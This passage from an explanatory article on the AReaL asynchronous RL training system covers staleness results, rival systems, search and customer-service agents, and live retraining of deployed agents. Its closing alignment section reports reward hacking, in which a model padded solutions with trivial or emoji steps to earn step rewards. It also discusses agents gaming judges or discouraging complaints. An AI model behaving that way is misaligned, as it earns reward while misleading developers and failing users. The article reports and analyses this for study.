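| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 66.9 | 89.5 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |

With the decoupled objective, AIME scores stay within a point of synchronous training up to a limit of 8 and then fall. The objective makes little difference at a limit of 1, where standard PPO lost at most 2.2 points on any of the paper's four tests. The standard PPO run at a limit of 4 ended below the untrained model and far below the run at 8. Training probably collapsed in that run, but we can't tell from a single run how often this would happen.

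A smaller test on eight GPUs suggests that one step of staleness is enough for most of the speedup. Allowing one step raised throughput by 76%, and allowing 16 raised it by 92%. The test limited the text to about 8,000 tokens, and longer answers may benefit more from a looser staleness limit. AIME 2024 scores were 31.7 with no staleness, 34.1 with a limit of 4 and 29.9 with a limit of 8. They show no clear trend, and their spread gives some idea of how much single runs vary.

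AReaL's longest runs may also have been too short to reveal instability. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), GRPO and the related algorithm GSPO both collapsed after about 425 steps at high staleness without extra stabilizers. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports no visible harm from a lag of about 3.3 steps, but only over 30 iterations.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, found that asynchronous training led to much lower scores over 300 steps. Their asynchronous 8B model averaged 36.3% on six mathematics benchmarks at its best, compared with 41.1% for synchronous training. For a 4B model that could run code while reasoning, the averages were 29.2% with asynchronous training and 45.1% with synchronous. These runs did not use the decoupled objective, so they resemble the standard PPO columns above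 more than they resemble AReaL as designed.

Li and colleagues also found that much of the staleness was avoidable. Some of it builds up while the model writes an answer, and the rest while the finished answer waits for training. When generation is faster than training, answers wait longer and grow staler, with no gain in speed. AReaL's rule allows such a backlog, with up to nine batches in progress or waiting when $\eta=8$. Discarding surplus answers, preferably the stalest, raised the two scores to 41.3% and 47.9%. In a timing test on six GPUs, a training step took 28 seconds with this filter, 26 without it and 97 in synchronous training.

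Researchers disagree about which policy the clip should be centered on. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) uses a recent one, as AReaL does. But in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a clip centered on the weights from the start of the batch failed to contain drift caused by stale data. The measured deviation was 699 times its floor, compared with 534 times with no clip and 1.9 times with a clip centered on the weights that generated the data. Hilton and colleagues had earlier found that, in their games, clipping around the generating policy slowed learning when the data were slightly stale but added stability when they were very stale. *Probe the Harness* (2026) found that details of the test setup, including the policy used in the PPO ratio, could change the outcome of comparisons between such methods or its interpretation.

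### Rival systems

Two outside tests confirm that AReaL processes data faster than synchronous verl, but both cast doubt on how well it learns. In *Laminar* (2025), Sheng, Tong and colleagues compared the two with their own asynchronous system, also called Laminar. On mathematics, Laminar averaged 2.56 times verl's throughput and 1.39 times AReaL's, which puts AReaL at roughly 1.8 times verl. Yet reward rose faster over elapsed time with synchronous verl than with AReaL, which was run with a staleness limit of 4. They attribute this to staleness and the mixing of model versions within an answer, although they did not test these causes separately. Guangming Sheng was first author of both this paper and the one that introduced verl.

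The other test, in *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025), trained a 1.5B model on grade-school mathematics with eight GPUs. AReaL had 2.2 times verl's throughput, but its model answered 68.1% of the test problems correctly, compared with 78.2% for verl's. *Periodic Asynchrony* suggests that stale data may be responsible. That would be surprising, because the training allowed only one step of staleness, which did almost no harm in AReaL's own experiments. A difference in configuration is at least as plausible an explanation.

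Some rival systems use a single version of the model for each answer. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one from researchers at the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Its generation GPUs hold several versions at once, and the system shifts GPUs to newer versions as the older ones run out of work. An answer's cache stays valid on any GPU with the same version, so the answer can move between those GPUs without the cache being rebuilt. With a 32B model, DORA had 1.11 to 1.17 times the throughput of a method that interrupts and resumes answers as AReaL does. Hu and colleagues implemented that method in their own framework and did not test AReaL itself. DORA also generates the whole of a long answer with an old version, whereas AReaL generates the later parts with newer ones.

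Generating and training at the same time is now the dominant approach for large-scale training, according to Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source libraries. One of those libraries, verl, now has a mode that works this way, so developers choosing between AReaL and verl can no longer rely on AReaL's 2025 speedups, which were measured against synchronous verl. The new mode's documentation, verl's *Recipe*, credits AReaL as one of the systems the mode borrows from. In a test with a 7B model on 128 GPUs, the new mode was 2.35 to 2.67 times as fast as verl's synchronous mode.

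verl's developers are more cautious about staleness than AReaL's. They recommend a staleness setting below 1, where 1 means roughly one step behind. In their test, 400 steps took 40.8 hours in synchronous mode, 20.0 hours at a setting of 0.1 and 17.4 hours at 0.5. By default, verl clips around the policy that generated the samples, but it has an option that approximates AReaL's decoupled objective.

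AReaL's fixed split of GPUs between generation and training has become a disadvantage too. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the best split may change during training as answers get longer, and in the *AReaL-Hex* tests, generation was often the bottleneck on H800 GPUs. A scheduler described in verl's *Dynamic Resource Scheduling for Fully-Async Training* can switch training GPUs to generation during a run and return them when the trainer needs them.

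## What the systems have been used to train

AReaL's first releases trained models to solve mathematics problems. Version 0.1, released in February 2025, included reproducible results for 1.5B and 7B models. Version 0.2, called AReaL-boba, followed in March with a 7B and a 32B model that Fu and colleagues described as state-of-the-art in mathematical reasoning. Both versions preceded fully asynchronous training, which version 0.3 added in June. The project publishes its code under the Apache 2.0 license, along with models and training data.

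Anyone with enough GPUs can repeat the runs in the AReaL paper, because the problems are public and Fu and colleagues list their settings, including a batch of 512 questions with 16 answers each. The mathematics problems come from DeepScaleR and the programming problems from DeepCoder. The 1.5B run took about 1,900 GPU-hours and the 32B run about 12,000.

RL raised scores much more on some tests than on others. An 8B model based on Llama improved from 23.3 to 42.6 on the 2025 AIME. The 32B programming model's rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, rose only from 1839 to 1889.

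### Search agents

An agent alternates between writing text and using tools, such as a search engine, so the length of a run depends on how many tool calls it makes and how long they take. In *Beyond Ten Turns*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that the longest runs of their search agent, ASearcher, produced up to a hundred times as many tokens as the shortest. A synchronous system would leave most of its GPUs waiting for those runs. Earlier projects avoided the problem by limiting agents to ten turns or fewer. AReaL can train on finished searches while the long ones continue, so Gao and colleagues could allow 128 turns. However, a long search can last through several model updates, which makes its data stale.

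ASearcher has two tools, a search engine and a web browser. A single model decides what to look up, summarizes the pages and writes the answer, and RL trains it on all three. The largest version starts from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model.

Training needs questions that the agent can answer only by searching. Gao and colleagues started with 304,000 questions from two public datasets and had a trained model try each one 16 times. They dropped questions that it never solved, solved at least half the time, or needed no more than one search to answer, which left 16,000.

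They also built an agent that makes easy questions harder. It can replace a name with a fact about the person or thing ("injection") or make a detail vaguer ("fuzzing"). One question began as "When was Michael P. Hein born?" After three changes, it had become a question about the birth date of an unnamed county executive who had let "a historic mountain railway" keep running between two towns in New York. From 14,107 starting questions, the agent produced 25,624 that QwQ-32B couldn't answer from memory.

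Vague questions can have more than one right answer. To catch these, the agent checks whether any of the QwQ-32B answers marked wrong would also fit. This check misses valid alternatives that QwQ-32B didn't give, so some ambiguous questions probably remain.

Training the 32B agent took about 16,000 GPU-hours. By step 200, its longest searches typically had around 40 tool calls, with peaks of 70, and produced more than 150,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues also report searches of over 100 calls and 400,000 tokens. Those probably come from the second stage of training, which used only questions that needed at least five tool calls.

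The table compares the trained agent with the best other open 32B agent on each test and with OpenAI's o3 using tools. Scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, averaged over four attempts for the open agents.

| Test | ASearcher | Gain from RL | Best other open 32B agent | o3 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (103 text-only questions) | 58.7 | 15.0 | 48.1 | 70.5 |
| xBench-DeepSearch | 51.1 | 22.4 | 40.3 | 66.7 |
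| Frames | 74.5 | about 15 | 67.0 | 84.0 |

ASearcher's whole lead over the other open agents comes from RL. Before RL, it scored 43.7 on GAIA, below the 48.1 of Search-o1, which uses the same QwQ-32B model without further training. The comparison with o3 is less direct, because o3's scores come from official reports rather than the same test setup. ASearcher reached 71.8 on GAIA when Gao and colleagues ran it 16 times per question and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, combine the results.

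It is less clear how much the 128-turn limit contributed. Forcing the trained agent to take more turns made it more accurate, which suggests that long searches help when answering, but not that the agent had to train on searches of that length. The version of the paper published at ICLR 2026, *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, puts more weight on the agent having learned without commercial models supplying its data or tools.

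### Customer-service agents

A customer service agent also has to deal with a customer whose behavior varies. τ²-bench tests agents in simulated airline, retail and telecom companies. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and changes them within the company's rules. It succeeds if the records end up in the right state.

In *From Self-Evolving Synthetic Data to Verifiable-Reward RL*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents for this test with AReaL and a data generator called AReaL-SEA. In the generator, one language-model agent writes tasks and another rejects the bad ones. Two more act out each remaining task as customer and assistant, and a fifth judges the conversation. When a conversation fails, the judge decides whether the task or the assistant was at fault, and the system revises its instructions for the next round. Each task comes with a program that checks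 the final records and supplies the reward for RL.

A 30B model solved 38.0% of airline tasks before training and 56.0% after supervised fine-tuning on the generated data. Without the revision step, it reached only 44.0%. With data from a pipeline that human experts had designed and tuned by hand, it reached 52.0%.

The table shows results for a 235B model trained on all three domains together. The last column gives the share of tasks that a model solved in all four attempts.

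| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average | Average, four out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, before training | 58.0 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 57.2 | 33.4 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 65.0 | 73.9 | 87.1 | 75.3 | 54.8 |
| After RL | 71.0 | 79.0 | 93.0 | 81.3 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 73.0 | 85.3 | 98.0 | 85.4 | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 86.2 | 98.0 | 84.7 | not given |
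| GPT-5 | 62.5 | 81.6 | 95.8 | 80.0 | 64.0 |

Three quarters of the gain in average score came from supervised fine-tuning. RL did more for reliability, adding 13.7 points to the share of tasks solved in all four attempts.

When the developers released the model in February 2026, they said it surpassed GPT-5 and was comparable to Gemini 3.0 Pro. The comparison to Gemini is generous, since the model averages four points lower. Separate models for each domain did better on airline (73.0) and telecom (98.3) but worse on retail (75.0). The lead over GPT-5 is small, and the paper lists identical telecom scores for GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking on all four measures, which suggests that at least one set was copied incorrectly. The comparisons with commercial models also favor the developers' model because it was trained on tasks written for these three domains, while the commercial models,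 all from 2025, are general-purpose.

RL also made an agent worse when the simulated customer was unreliable. In the telecom tasks, the customer can use tools too. A 30B model that hadn't been fine-tuned to play the customer often ignored the agent's instructions and used the wrong tools, so the agent got no reward even if it had done everything right. Training with this customer lowered the 30B agent's score from 85.4% to 75.6%. After Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the customer model, the same training raised the agent's score to 95.6%.

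### Use by others

In January 2026 the open-source group CAMEL-AI released SETA, a project that used AReaL to train agents to work in the command line. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (October 2026) uses the AReaL training data for τ²-bench. An outside contributor added support for Huawei's Ascend chips, which gives developers an alternative to Nvidia GPUs.

Ant Group's part is larger. Its staff co-wrote ASearcher, its Data Intelligence Lab helped with data, and its supercomputing team helped run AReaL on large clusters. This is good evidence that Ant invests in AReaL, but it doesn't establish whether Ant uses AReaL to train the models in its products.

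### Training agents that are already in use

ASearcher's developers built the agent and its training together, but many companies already have an agent and don't want to rewrite it. Such an agent normally sends its prompts to a model service, whose address and access key are in the agent's settings. With AReaL 1.0, a developer can replace the address and key so that the prompts go to AReaL, without changing the agent's code. AReaL answers them with the model being trained and can use the exchanges as training data. In March 2026, Fu and colleagues published an example that trains OpenClaw, a personal assistant that handles email, calendars and messages.

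AReaL 2.0 extends this to agents that are serving real users. In April 2026 Binhang Yuan of HKUST, a co-founder of the AReaL community, still listed its main parts as future work (Yuan (2026), in *AReaL 2.0*). By July, Yan and colleagues had a prototype with four components:

- The gateway receives the agent's requests, checks that the sender has access and converts them to a common format.
- The router assigns each conversation to one data proxy and keeps it there, because a task may take many turns and the reward may come only at the end.
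- The data proxy passes requests to the model and records the conversation, including tool calls and their results. It also keeps the exact tokens the model produced. The agent sees only text, and splitting that text into tokens again could give a different sequence from the one the model generated.
- The compute worker runs the model and trains it on the recorded conversations.

Yan and colleagues connected the prototype to Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research. They describe how the connection works but report no measurements, so there is no evidence yet that Hermes improved.

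Most of their paper proposes a larger system. It would record every step of an agent's work in a standard form:

$$e_t=\langle o_t,\ h_t,\ a_t,\ y_t,\ r_t,\ m_t\rangle$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent could observe at step $t$, $h_t$ its internal state (such as its plan), $a_t$ its action, $y_t$ the outcome, $r_t$ the reward and $m_t$ other details, such as the model version and the customer the data belong to. The reward can be added later, for instance when a customer reopens a support ticket. The record would also show whether the company may use the data for training, and the system would remove sensitive information before any learning.

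A "control plane" would then determine what to change. If an agent keeps missing the same fact, adding it to the agent's memory may be enough, but a failure that persists across many customers and tasks may require new weights. Each change would have to pass tests on replayed past conversations before going to a small share of users, and operators could reverse it if something went wrong.

The prototype has none of these checks. Yan and colleagues say that it covers only weight updates, and that replay testing, privacy enforcement and the control plane remain to be built. The prototype can therefore change a live model, but the parts meant to make such changes safe exist only as a design. A company using it would need to add its own checks. Yan and colleagues warn that "not all rewards are safe to optimize directly". For example, an agent rewarded when customers don't reopen their tickets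 might learn to discourage them from complaining again instead of solving their problems.

### What this means for alignment

The behavior a model learns when trained with ReaLHF or AReaL depends mainly on the reward, and the group has studied how rewards go wrong. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses ReaLHF to test whether learned reward models help in mathematics, where a program can already check the final answer. Some reward models predict whether a whole solution is correct, while process reward models score each step of the reasoning.

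They trained a 1.5B Qwen2 model with several rewards and tested it on the MATH benchmark:

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 24.90% |
| Correct final answer | 30.58% |
| Correct answer + whole-solution score | 30.57% |
| Correct answer + step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answer + step scores with both remedies | 31.44% |

The whole-solution score made no difference, probably because it only estimates what the program already checks. The step scores did serious damage. Since nearly every harmless step earned a positive score, the model could earn more reward by writing more steps. It learned to write long lists of trivial steps, such as "Understand pattern", and eventually steps of just one word or an emoji. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers intended.

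Gao and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero. Good steps then get no reward and bad ones get a negative reward, so padding a solution no longer helps. The second, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last gets none because the check on the final answer covers it. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. These add up to 0.9, the first step's score, and the total would stay the same if more steps were added after the first.

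The remedies stopped the hacking, but the step scores then added less than one percentage point over the correct-answer reward alone. For the strongest 7B model in the study, RL with this reward raised accuracy by only 0.08 points in total, from 83.30% to 83.38%, when the model always chose its most probable next token. Accuracy rose much more when the model sampled its answers at random.

The researchers could also see that something was wrong because they had a reliable test of the final answer. RLHF often has no such test, so a model that has learned to exploit the reward model may appear to have improved. AReaL's mathematics and programming runs don't use learned rewards, but ASearcher's 32B agent does, because a language model judges its answers during training. Judging a final answer is easier than scoring each step, as a process reward model does, but an agent could still learn to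 write answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

Even with a reliable check, a model may learn to work out what its grader rewards and pursue that when its users want something else. Benchmark scores like those in the AReaL paper would not reveal this, because on a mathematics problem the grader rewards the answer the user wants. AReaL's published mathematics and programming runs lasted at most 250 steps, which may be too short for such a tendency to develop. But AReaL is designed to make longer RL runs practical, so this is a concern for models people may train with it later.

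The AReaL paper does not discuss the positive or negative effects of the work on society. The NeurIPS conference asks authors whether their papers do so, and Fu and colleagues answered no, on the grounds that optimizing a training system has "a limited social impact".

There is a reasonable case for that answer. Under the conference's guidelines, a paper on a generic method for optimizing neural networks needn't point out that the method could help people make deepfakes faster. AReaL is similarly general, and anyone who wanted to train a harmful model in 2025 could have used verl instead, though training would have taken longer. Faster training also helps safety researchers, as the group's reward study shows.

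The argument against calling AReaL's impact "limited" is that cost restricts who can train capable models and how far they can take the training. AReaL roughly halved the time for some runs, and its stated mission is to make building agents accessible and cheap. Several of the same researchers took a different view a few months later. In the AReaL-SEA paper, Gao and colleagues warn that agents with better tool use could automate harmful work or take unauthorized actions, and they recommend strict permissions and auditing. "Limited" was a fair description when AReaL was a faster way to train models on mathematics problems, but it is much harder to defend for AReaL 2.0, which can retrain an agent on its users' conversations while they are still using it.
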